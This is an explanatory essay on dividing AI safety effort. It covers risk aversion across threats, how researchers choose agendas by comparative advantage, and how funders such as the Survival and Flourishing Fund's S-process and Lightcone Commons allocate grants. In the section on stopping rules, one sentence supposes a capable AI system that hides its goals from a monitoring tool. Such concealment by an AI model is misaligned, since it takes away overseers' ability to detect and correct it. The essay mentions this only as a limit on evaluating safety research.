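Suppose a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening. A donor can fund a health programme that does 1 unit of good either way, or safety work that does 10 units of good if the catastrophe happens and none otherwise. Both do 1 unit of good on average.

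| | Value of the world without a catastrophe (90%) | Value of the world with one (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| No gift | 100 | 0 |
| Health programme | 101 | 1 |
| Safety work | 100 | 10 |

A donor who mainly wants to avoid terrible outcomes should choose the safety work, because it improves the worst case most. But the safety work has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing, so the health programme is the better choice for a donor who mainly wants to avoid making no difference. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared causes under several kinds of risk aversion in 2023 and similarly found that work on existential risk looked better to people averse to bad outcomes than to people averse to making no difference.

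Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *On the Desire to Make a Difference* that this second kind of aversion conflicts with benevolence, because it can lead someone to choose a worse set of prospects for the world. Suppose that without any gift, the future is equally likely to be worth 10 units or 0. One grant adds 1 unit either way, so the future will be worth 11 or 1. Another adds nothing in the good case and 12 units in the bad one, so the future will be worth 10 or 12. The second grant gives the world a better best case and a far better worst case, with the same probabilities, but a donor who insists on making a difference whatever happens would choose the first. The paper shows that milder versions of the aversion can lead to the same kind of mistake.

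They also argue that wanting to be sure of helping can be self-defeating when many people share that wish. Suppose 1,000 donors can each do 1 unit of good for certain or take an independent 1 percent chance of doing 200. If all of them choose certainty, they do 1,000 units of good. If all of them take the chance, they do 2,000 on average, with only about a 3 percent chance of doing less than 1,000. The donors' wish to be sure of helping therefore leaves the people they want to help worse off, even if those people also dislike risk.

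The decision should account for harms such as demoralised donors and lost public support, but these harms don't make a unit of good more valuable when a particular person produces it.

An altruist who uses minimax regret should therefore apply it to the whole field's allocation. Suppose other funders already support 65 people working on takeover and 15 on misuse, and one more funder can support ten. All ten should work on misuse, which brings the field to 65/25, close to the 60/30 split that minimizes the largest regret. If takeover is the real threat, those ten people will have achieved nothing, but the field will have been better prepared for either outcome.

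## Which agenda an individual researcher should choose

A funder can put 60 people on one threat and 30 on another, but most researchers can work on only one agenda at a time. They could join the agenda that experts rank highest, or the one where their own work would be strongest.

### A worked example with two researchers

Suppose a unit of output is worth 1.5 on agenda X and 1 on agenda Y. In a year, Ana can produce 4 units on X or 9 on Y, and Ben can produce 3 on X or 2 on Y.

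| Ana works on | Ben works on | Value of Ana's work | Value of Ben's work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Y | X | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Y | Y | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| X | Y | 6 | 2 | 8 |

If both follow the ranking and work on X, the total is 10.5. The total is higher if Ana works on Y and Ben works on X, even though Ana is better than Ben at X. Ana gives up 2.25 units of Y for each unit of X she produces, while Ben gives up only two-thirds of a unit. Ben therefore has a comparative advantage in X. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* defines the term as being able to produce something at a lower opportunity cost than someone else.

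Now suppose Ana can produce only 5 units of Y. Her work there would be worth 5, against 6 on X, so both of them should join the top-ranked agenda. In general, a researcher should choose X if:

value of a unit of X / value of a unit of Y > own output on Y / own output on X

The left side is 1.5 in both examples. Ana's ratio on the right is 2.25 in the original example and 1.25 in the new one. A researcher should therefore choose the top-ranked agenda unless their personal advantage on the lower-ranked one is larger than the top agenda's lead in value. With her original output, Ana should join X only if a unit of it is worth more than 2.25.

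### When the best choice depends on other people

Neither Ana nor Ben needs to know what the other is doing, because a unit of output is worth the same however many units the field already has. In *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours makes this point about careers in general, arguing that people should take their own best option unless their choices affect one another.

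In its example, Carlie can produce 2 units of impact in research or 7 in outreach, and Dave can produce 1 or 4. Both should do outreach if there is room for both. If a group needs only one person in each role, Carlie should do outreach and Dave research, for a total of 8 units rather than the 6 they would produce with the roles swapped. Dave then does the job he is worse at, even though Carlie would do it better. The same division is best if the value of each kind of work is the square root of the units produced, with a total value of 3.65 against 3.32 if both do outreach.

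Choosing by comparative advantage works only if people respond to one another's choices. If Dave will do outreach whatever Carlie does, and only one person is needed there, Carlie should do research. 80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage matters less in large populations, where one more person barely changes the marginal return. Many AI safety agendas are small enough for comparative advantage to matter, since a tenth person is a large addition to a group of nine.

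When jobs are limited, one person's choice also affects which jobs are left for others. If X has only one post and Ana takes it, Ben has to work on Y and the total falls to 8. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests asking hiring managers how good the next-best candidate is and what that person would do if turned down. It acknowledges that nobody can compare every person with every role, and advises people to start from their own best option and adjust as they learn about the alternatives.

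80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* applies this reasoning to someone who considers AI a more pressing risk than pandemics but has a medical background. If this person ignored what others were doing, they might retrain in machine learning. But the community also needs biologists, and few of its members are better placed to work on pandemics. Greg Lewis, who trained as a doctor, chose to work on biological risks partly for this reason.

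### Why a ranking can mislead one person

80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* gives a simple formula for a person's expected impact in a career:

average impact of the option × personal fit

Personal fit is a person's long-term productivity in a job divided by the average productivity of the people likely to take it. A ranking of agendas can at best estimate that average, but individual productivity varies a great deal. A study of leading figures in several fields found that the most prolific 10 percent made about half of all contributions, while the least prolific half made about 15 percent. People in the top tenth therefore averaged about five times the overall mean, and people in the bottom half about 0.3 times.

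If AI safety has a similar distribution, someone in the top tenth on agenda Y would produce work worth 5, compared with 0.45 (0.3 × 1.5) for someone in the bottom half on agenda X. That gap is far larger than the difference in value between the agendas. However, the study counted contributions without measuring their importance, and some of the difference was probably luck, since two equally able people may choose equally promising questions and find that one is much easier to answer.

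Rankings are also a poor guide to what one more person would add. O'Brien and colleagues asked survey respondents about a sum large enough to pay for a whole team, and a published ranking doesn't change when newcomers crowd into the top agenda. Even if everyone agreed on the ranking of problems, 80,000 Hours would put only about 40 percent of a community's people on the best one. It suggests 23 percent for the next one or two and 15 percent for neglected areas that might later become the best. The rest would work on research into priorities or in areas with a high chance of success. These figures are rough guesses about whole causes, not research agendas.

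A ranking may also be out of date before a newcomer has finished training. In late 2025 MATS, a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on established agendas, but most of them expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine work. This forecast is weak evidence, because the interviewers reported general impressions and did not check how earlier predictions had turned out, but it still gives a student a reason not to build a career around one popular technique.

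General statements about what a field needs can mislead people in the same way. *The career and the community* (2019) recalls that effective altruist organisations once described their work as "talent-constrained". Many talented graduates took this as an invitation but could not find jobs because they lacked particular skills.

### Why a newcomer might follow the ranking anyway

Ana's choice of Y depends on her estimate that she can produce 9 units of it, and newcomers often misjudge their own ability. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* reports an analysis of hundreds of studies on how well employers predict job performance. The best method, a structured interview, had a correlation with performance of only 0.42. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to relying on intuition, had a correlation of 0.19.

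Suppose the average researcher would produce 4 units a year on either agenda. Ana expects to be average on X, but an early project suggests that she could produce 9 units on Y. If such predictions have a correlation of 0.42 with actual output, and both vary by the same amount, she should expect to keep only 42 percent of her apparent advantage. That gives her 6.1 units on Y (4 + 0.42 × 5), barely more than the 6 she would achieve on X. If she is relying on intuition, with a correlation of 0.19, she should expect about 5 units on Y and choose X. A strong early impression can therefore justify leaving the top-ranked agenda only if the evidence behind it is unusually good.

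Even experienced selectors find it hard to predict who will do well in AI safety. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026), an unsigned working analysis, compares fellows' applications with their mentors' later ratings. Application data explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The related overview, MATS (2026), reports that coding test scores predicted who was admitted but were almost unrelated to mentors' ratings.

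These figures could overstate or understate how accurate the model is. A model fitted to so few people tends to look more accurate than it is. But the analysis was limited to people who had already passed selection, and it is harder to predict differences within such a group than among all applicants. The ratings also seem to reflect one overall impression of each fellow, so they may not show who suits which agenda.

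Researchers can also learn new skills, so an agenda that suits them poorly today may suit them well in two years. 80,000 Hours advises people to ask what they could become good at rather than what they are good at now. Of the 123 former MATS fellows who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). Successful alumni were probably more likely to answer, and nobody asked respondents what they would have learned elsewhere.

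Another reason to follow the ranking is that experts' opinions are evidence. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which a person values option A at 10 units and option B at 11, while the rest of the community values them at 30 and 10. If the person gives the community's estimates even 5 percent weight, option A becomes slightly better. Experienced researchers may have seen several similar projects fail for reasons that a newcomer would need a year to discover. Some also advise newcomers to start with narrow problems that give quick feedback and take on more ambitious ones later.

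Newcomers have more reason to defer to experts about an agenda's value than about their own ability to contribute to it. They have little basis for judging whether a unit of X is worth 1.5 or 2.5, but they can soon learn something about whether they can produce 9 units of Y or only 5. When experts disagree widely about an agenda, newcomers would have to choose which experts to follow, so their own fit should count for more.

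### Where mentors and jobs are

An agenda with a high average value is little use to a newcomer who can't get trained or hired to work on it. There are few senior researchers who can supervise newcomers, and many of them work on established agendas. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring and training information, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical researchers counted in September 2025. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

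Employers with little time to supervise staff can tolerate few hiring mistakes. MATS found that they rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trust. A newcomer may therefore do better to join a good mentor on the second-ranked agenda than to work alone on the first. After a year, they will have more skill and a reference that other employers understand.

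But taking a place on a popular agenda may add less than it seems. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS fellowship, which made about 120 offers. According to the MATS analysis, fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants are largely guesswork, so someone who narrowly missed a place was probably about as good as the person who got it. Taking the place therefore adds a lot only if the rejected applicant finds useful work elsewhere. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that the field may be losing many promising people after such rejections.

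Some people's comparative advantage may lie outside research. Leaders of 38 organisations found chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI among the hardest people to hire, according to *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025). Research managers are also scarce, and someone can manage research well without being an outstanding researcher. An average interpretability researcher who speaks Mandarin and understands Chinese policy might do more good in governance, even if interpretability ranks higher.

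### The drift towards easy problems

People who choose an agenda because they make quick progress on it may end up working on problems that don't matter. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines two new graduates. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on AI debate and produces small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

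If this happens across a whole field, most researchers end up on problems where progress is easy to show. Wentworth thinks many people also turn away from hard problems within seconds of seeing no way to start, then rationalize it. He would recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc, because he thinks they can see where to begin.

In terms of the earlier example, Wentworth thinks a unit of progress on many popular agendas is worth almost nothing, so being productive on them doesn't help. But he asks readers to take it as given that most of the field works on the wrong problems, and he accepts that the easy problems in his account of Alice and Bob could turn out to be the right ones. A reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Even so, the Alice and Bob example is a good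 warning against treating quick results as evidence that an agenda is important.

Job and funding incentives may add to this drift. One researcher publicly thanked people who had tried and failed to solve ambitious safety problems, arguing that these incentives are biased against such work. Others agreed about jobs, because AI companies tend to direct staff towards problems that matter to the companies now. They disagreed about funding, because one large funder had recently granted about $40 million in a year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety.

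Ambitious proposals still have a practical disadvantage, because they rarely have short-term milestones and few people are qualified to judge them. People with savings, a secure academic post or a long grant can bear this risk more easily than people who need a job next year, so they may have a comparative advantage in ambitious work even if their technical skills are ordinary.

### The cost of changing topic

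Researchers who already work on one agenda also have to consider what they would lose by leaving it. Suppose someone does work worth 6 a year now and could do work worth 8 a year on another agenda, but only after spending a year learning and producing nothing. If they have T useful years left, staying yields 6T and moving yields 8(T − 1). These are equal when T is 4, so moving is worthwhile only for someone who expects to have more than four useful years left. If learning takes three months instead of a year, the break-even point falls to one year. Researchers who expect dangerous AI in three years should therefore make only moves that require little retraining, while those who expect it in 20 years have time to retrain for longer.

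There is little direct evidence on how much output AI safety researchers lose when they change topic. When the MATS fellowship scores applicants, it counts directly relevant research experience in full, but multiplies the research score by 0.85 if the experience is in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one. If output fell by the same proportions, a unit of work on the new agenda would have to be worth about 1.18 times as much to justify a move to a neighbouring area, or 1.67 times as much to justify a move to a distant one. But the fellowship chose these weights by judgement, and MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* (2026) treats the size of the discounts as an open question.

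Research on other professions suggests that part of the loss from switching comes from leaving colleagues. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which star investment analysts tended to fall in industry rankings after moving to another firm, even though they stayed in the same profession. A safety researcher who changes both agenda and employer might lose a helpful team as well as expertise.

But changing topic doesn't always lead to worse work. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists moved away from their earlier topics and still did well, though their secure funding gave them far more time to recover from a slow start than a junior researcher has on a one-year grant.

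### Testing fit cheaply

A researcher can learn about their fit before committing years to an agenda. 80,000 Hours recommends starting with the cheapest tests and reconsidering after each one:

1. Read about the work for 2 to 5 hours.
2. Spend 2 to 20 hours talking to people who do it.
3. Complete a short project in 1 to 4 weeks.
4. Take a job, internship or course lasting 2 to 24 months.

As a short project, a researcher choosing between two agendas can reproduce part of a recent result from each, then ask someone who has supervised newcomers on that agenda how the attempt compares with other newcomers' work. Any single opinion may be wrong, so 80,000 Hours suggests averaging at least five. Applying for several jobs is another test, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail. MATS reports that mentors working on interpretability gave more weight to mathematics and research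 skill, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and social skills.

Spending a month testing an agenda can be worthwhile even if the test is unreliable. Suppose Ana would do work worth 6 a year on X, and thinks it equally likely that her work on Y would be worth 9 or 3 a year. Without a test, both agendas have an expected value of 6. If a one-month project gives the right answer 70 percent of the time, a good result raises the expected value of her work on Y to 7.2, and after a bad result she can choose X. Her average across the two results rises to 6.6 a year. She gives up about 0.5 of work during the month, and the higher average makes up for that within the first year.

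Publishing the project makes it useful even if the result is disappointing. The leaders Barnes surveyed strongly advised applicants to show their work in public, because employers need evidence that someone can do the job.

Some organisations told MATS that four-week work trials would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. But employers also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A month is therefore enough to find out whether someone can run experiments on an established agenda, but too short to learn much about whether they could start a new one.

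On a hard problem like Alice's, a month without results is also weak evidence of poor fit, because most people would have none by then. She could instead test her fit by writing down her best idea and why she expects it to fail, then asking someone who has worked on the problem for years whether they already knew that reason.

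## How AI safety funders divide their money

In 2026 about a dozen funders supply most of the philanthropic money for AI safety, and they choose grants differently. Some have staff look for projects, some combine the ratings of outside evaluators, and others give individuals a budget to spend on their own judgement.

### Budgets in 2026

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, estimates how much 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Manifund runs a funding platform and is one of the 13.

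| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) | How it finds most grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Staff research, with some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No route for applications |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Staff research, mostly on behalf of large donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Staff research |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | No unsolicited requests |
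| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Applications rated by outside evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Applications rated by outside evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No open applications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Calls for proposals |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | 7 | 33 | Open applications |

The 2026 figures add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. The 2026 total overstates the money for AI safety because Coefficient Giving's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Some money is also counted twice, such as when one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is an estimate, and Longview's comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.

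On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied 72 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply 54 percent in 2026. One way to measure concentration is to divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares, which gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be equally concentrated. For these 13 funders, the result is 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

The funders that take general applications expect to give only about 8 percent of the 2026 total. Outsiders can also apply to Coefficient Giving's open calls on particular subjects, so their access is somewhat better than that share alone would imply.

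### Grants that staff go looking for

Coefficient Giving's staff find most grants through their own research. This suits a funder that wants to make large bets on people it knows well, as Karnofsky advised. But Coefficient Giving provides the largest share of the field's money, and an idea that its staff never come across, or don't believe in, has little chance of getting any of it.

Coefficient Giving's grants are also getting larger. The public list for its main AI fund shows 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025, or about $1.7 million each, and 75 grants worth $240.6 million so far in 2026, or about $3.2 million each. The list leaves out several of the biggest grants. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that, of all the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million the funder has made, most were made this year. The largest for AI safety is $160 million for Resolution,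 a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

Limited staff time probably contributes to this. If a funder more than doubles its spending and each grant takes weeks to investigate, it has to investigate faster, hire more people or make bigger grants. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and encourages grantees to consider how they could spend more. Encouraging a group to spend more works well if it is below its critical mass, but less well if its returns are already diminishing.

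Open calls bring in ideas that a funder's staff haven't come across. In 2025 Coefficient Giving invited proposals for technical research in 21 areas and offered roughly $40 million, or more if the proposals were good enough, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026). Split evenly, that would have been about $1.9 million per area. Such a call spreads money more widely than a search for the best team, but only among the areas that staff chose.

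### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 and distributes money mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. It uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", in which outside evaluators called recommenders read the applications. Each recommender estimates a marginal value curve for every project, which shows the value of the first dollar and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.

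An algorithm turns the curves into grants (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). It cycles through the recommenders, each time giving some of one recommender's money to the project where that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders then discuss the results and revise their curves. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how much money to entrust to each.

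Suppose two recommenders, Mei and Tom, have $200,000 each. They are considering three projects, none of which can use more than $200,000.

| Value of the first and second $100,000 | Mei | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Monitoring | 8, 5 | 9, 6 |
| Security | 4, 2 | 8, 4 |

Mei goes first and gives $100,000 to theory, which she values at 10. Tom gives $100,000 to monitoring. The first $100,000 for monitoring was worth 8 to Mei, but the next is worth only 5. She therefore gives her second $100,000 to theory, and Tom gives his second $100,000 to security. The result is the same if Tom goes first.

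Other rules divide the same $400,000 differently:

| Rule | Theory | Monitoring | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take turns | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Split the cost of shared choices | $150,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Average the two sets of values | $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Fund only what both value | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Theory gets more money when recommenders take turns than under the other methods, even though Tom considers theory worthless. SFF says the process is meant to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone likes a little. It therefore protects minority views, as Kitcher thought a research community should.

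Taking turns also lets a recommender gain by leaving a popular project to others. Mei benefits when Tom pays for monitoring, so she might understate how much she values it. Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, uses a version of the S-process that reduces this problem. According to *Lightcone Commons*, participants who want to fund the same thing split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Mei and Tom would each pay $50,000 towards the first $100,000 for monitoring. Mei would then put her last $50,000 into theory, and Tom would put his into monitoring.

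Someone can still pay less by hiding their interest. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that participants can game the system to some extent, but thinks others would notice. He has taken part in SFF's process four times and is an evaluator for the new platform, so he knows it well but isn't a neutral judge. A harder problem is that the curves are only opinions. If Mei overestimates the value of theory, the algorithm will still allocate money according to her mistaken curve.

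### What the S-process has funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million. Eight grants, each over $1 million, made up about a third of the total. Six of the twelve recommenders worked in the Main Track, and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. Shapira's *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) describes the Freedom Track as concerned with avoiding concentrations of authority and the Fairness Track with using AI to empower people who lack power.

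The tracks chose quite different projects. Of the 88 grants, 33 had money from only one track and nine had money from all three. MIRI received $1,561,000 from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. A single committee that averaged everyone's views would probably have given MIRI much less. But the comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because a track can run out of money before it funds a project it favors.

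SFF also gives some weight to consensus through a simulated recommender that averages the other recommenders' curves. In 2025 it accounted for about a tenth of the money, including $676,000 of the $919,000 for FAR.AI, a research organisation that several recommenders apparently liked but few ranked first.

The division of money among tracks is flexible. SFF expected Freedom Track recommendations to total between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but they totaled $13.99 million. The estimate was the same for the main 2026 round, where the track accounted for $31.22 million of the $63.13 million recommended. Funders can change how much they entrust to each recommender after seeing the recommendations, so the final division depends on both their plans and which recommenders persuaded them.

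The 2026 round, which Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz funded together, went less smoothly. The organiser's chief executive acknowledged confusion, delays and objections from evaluators, and said some recommended projects never received money through the process. SFF now asks a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on disputed grants. The panel may catch harmful projects, but it also moves the process slightly towards consensus.

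### One person with a budget

Some funders let individuals make grants alone. On Manifund, applicants post proposals in public, and people called regrantors decide independently which to support. Between the start of 2026 and 1 November, Manifund moved about $7.05 million to roughly 167 projects, an average of about $42,000 each. Decisions can take only days, which suits small, early or strange projects that wouldn't justify weeks of staff time at a large foundation.

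SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each to make quick "speculation grants". More than 95 percent of the applications that its recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already received a speculation grant. Applicants therefore usually need to convince one person with a budget before recommenders in the S-process evaluate their project.

Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme with a different incentive. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the $10,000 returns to the grantor's budget. This lets a project start before the round ends. But a grantor who wants the money back has to predict what the evaluators will like, which weakens the independence that makes individual grantors useful. A grantor who gives $10,000 to each of ten projects recovers $60,000 if six of them are awarded at least that much, but may recover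 nothing if all ten are unpopular with the evaluators, even if one later proves the most valuable.

Evaluators on the platform receive 2 percent of the money funders direct through them. The fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading funders, years before anyone learns whether the grants did any good.

### Governments and the OpenAI Foundation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. The fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so a researcher who wins one of its grants may still depend partly on philanthropists and AI companies.

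In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund university-led work on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance through their AI Forge programme, with awards of about $1.5 million over one year. Rules like these direct money to established academics and named topics. They are a poor fit for an independent theorist, or for a problem that takes five years to show results, but they bring in researchers whom philanthropic funders may not know.

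The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. This covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of models, and AI's effects on young people. These priorities lean more towards misuse than misaligned takeover, which could balance the rest of the field. But by November the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants, so outsiders couldn't yet check where the money went.

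### Whether several funders diversify anything

Suppose a good but strange project has a 20 percent chance of convincing any one funder. With five independent funders, its chance of convincing at least one is 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). If three of the five follow the same adviser, there are only three independent judgements, and the chance falls to 49 percent. If all five follow that adviser, it falls to 20 percent.

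AI safety funders overlap in both donors and advisers:

- Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. He also supplied $29.03 million of SFF's main 2026 round and is a funder of Lightcone Commons, which counts Tallinn among its funders too.
- Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, were SFF recommenders in 2025 and are now evaluators for Lightcone Commons.
- The head of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund advises Schmidt Sciences, as does Ajeya Cotra, a former programme director at Coefficient Giving.
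- Macroscopic is working with another funder on a call worth about $10 million for research on countries other than the US and China, as Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes.

These links don't show that the funders make the same decisions. Mowshowitz may rank projects very differently from Coefficient Giving's staff, and SFF's tracks disagreed a good deal even though one donor paid for them all. A single fund can therefore include varied judgements, and a new fund that hires familiar evaluators may add little variety. SFF also publishes recommendations that Tallinn's money didn't cover, for other donors to use (Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025)). This brings in more money but extends the influence of the same evaluators.

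A long list of funders can also hide dependence on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal funders and argues that diversified funding will help the organisation survive changes in the funding environment. But a grant record at Longterm Wiki (2026) shows that in September 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $28.675 million over three years. If that grant is part of the announced total, Coefficient Giving supplied up to 96 percent of it, and FAR.AI would lose most of its budget if that funder withdrew.

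SFF tries to reduce such dependence with matching pledges, in which Tallinn promises money only if other donors contribute. These pledges made up about 28 percent of its 2025 recommendations. MIRI, for example, had to attract outside donations to claim $1,392,000 of its $1,607,000. Matching encourages organisations to find more supporters, though it favours organisations that are good at fundraising.

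Several budgets also depend on the value of AI companies. Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, according to Shapira, and the OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI. Mowshowitz expects more donations when the two companies go public and people can sell their shares. A fall in AI share prices could therefore shrink many safety budgets at once. This would be less harmful if prices fell because progress had slowed, since the field would then have more time. The conflict of interest is a stronger concern, because strict limits on AI development could reduce the wealth of the people who fund work on those limits. When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI company, its policy is to donate the stake to a malaria charity. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

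Independent judgement also makes it more likely that someone will fund a harmful project. If each of five funders independently has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly supporting such a project, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 percent. Neither the S-process nor Lightcone Commons lets one evaluator veto another's choice. This works well for unpopular research that can at worst waste money, but poorly for projects that could speed up AI development or spread dangerous knowledge.

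### How the portfolio has moved

No funder publishes a full breakdown of the field's grants by research agenda. The most detailed recent attempt is a public dataset on the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026. It sorts 323 events, such as grants, important papers and the founding of organisations, into 18 lines of work.

Work on foundations and strategy, which includes philosophy, forecasting and mathematical theories of agents, fell from 67 percent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 percent in 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 percent. The dataset records 24 new organisations in 2024 and seven in 2025. Many of those new in 2024 are small groups that specialise in interpretability, security or monitoring.

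These figures show the direction of change better than its size. The first period has only nine events, so its 67 percent is six events. The compiler also warns that the counts measure how densely events were collected, not how much happened. The events for recent years come from a thorough search of original sources, while those for earlier years rely more on retrospectives. Some of the apparent boom in 2024 may therefore reflect better records.

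The same dataset lists grants and government programmes worth $763.6 million:

| Line of work | Amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building the field (institutes, training and regranting) | 326.1 | 43% |
| Evaluations | 96.7 | 13% |
| Interpretability | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| All other lines of work | 256.2 | 34% |
| Not assigned to a line of work | 83.6 | 11% |

Interpretability receives more money than the dataset shows. The dataset counts regranting programmes as field-building, even if some of that money later pays interpretability researchers. It also excludes what AI companies spend on their own teams and a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. By the dataset's count, interpretability papers rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, which would be hard to explain without funding.

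The figure for evaluations is more informative because almost all of the money arrived in 2024 and 2025, mostly from governments. Several new national institutes chose the subject within two years, which turned a neglected agenda into one of the better-funded ones. Part of this money is in multi-year budgets that governments have announced, so researchers have received less than the total.

Funders also still support theory. In 2025 SFF recommended $244,000 for the Agent Foundations Field Network, which works on mathematical theories of agents. Resolution's $160 million is for both alignment theory and experiments, and is nearly five times what SFF recommended for all 88 of its grants that year. A single decision of this size can change an agenda's share of the field more than years of small grants.

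### Staged funding and stopping rules

A funder can limit the risk of a large grant by paying in stages. ARPA-E, the US government's agency for advanced energy research, sets technical milestones and can stop or expand projects midway. Suppose ten projects each need $1 million for a first stage and $4 million to finish, and two of them would succeed. Finishing all ten would cost $50 million, or $25 million per success.

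If a review after the first stage judges each project correctly 80 percent of the time, the funder finishes about three projects and spends $22.8 million for an average of 1.6 successes, or about $14 million each. If the review is right only half the time, the funder finishes five projects and spends $30 million for one success, which is worse than having no review. The review has to be right about 57 percent of the time to be worth using.

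Resolution's grant also has stages. NeuronFeed's *Resolution secures 160M grant to accelerate AI alignment research* reports that $108 million is base funding and the other $52 million depends on hiring targets and computing needs. These conditions stop money from sitting unused, but they don't measure whether the research is working, since an organisation could meet its hiring targets while pursuing a method that fails.

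A useful stopping rule needs an early measurement that predicts the final result, and the funder should choose that measurement before seeing how the project turns out. An energy agency can measure how much energy a battery stores. A safety funder can test whether a monitoring tool catches misbehaviour that researchers planted in a model, but not whether it would catch a more capable system that hides its goals. Early measurements may also be less accurate for some kinds of research than for others. If a slow theoretical agenda always looks unproductive after a year, an annual review will always stop it, even if the review judges quick experiments accurately.

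Resolution disputes the idea that theory is harder to judge, arguing in *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that theorists have more sources of ground truth than people trying to raise a benchmark score. This is fair for mathematics, because others can check a proof. But a correct proof can still rest on assumptions that a dangerous system wouldn't satisfy, so a proof would be a better milestone for finishing the theory than for reducing the risk.

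### Lotteries among good proposals

Some public research funders use lotteries to choose among proposals that have passed review. The first round of grantmaking.ai, a programme run under Manifund, shows where a lottery might help in AI safety. The round received 581 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared $1 million. If the organisers had awarded 33 grants by lottery among the endorsed proposals, each proposal would have had a 36 percent chance of funding.

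How much benefit a lottery gives up depends on how well the reviewers can rank the endorsed proposals. If the 33 projects they like best would do 50 percent more good than the average endorsed proposal, a lottery gives up a third of the possible benefit. If their ranking within the endorsed group is guesswork, as MATS found for the top fifth of its applicants, a lottery loses nothing and saves the time they would have spent arguing. It also gives a chance to projects that the same few advisers would otherwise turn down at one fund after another.

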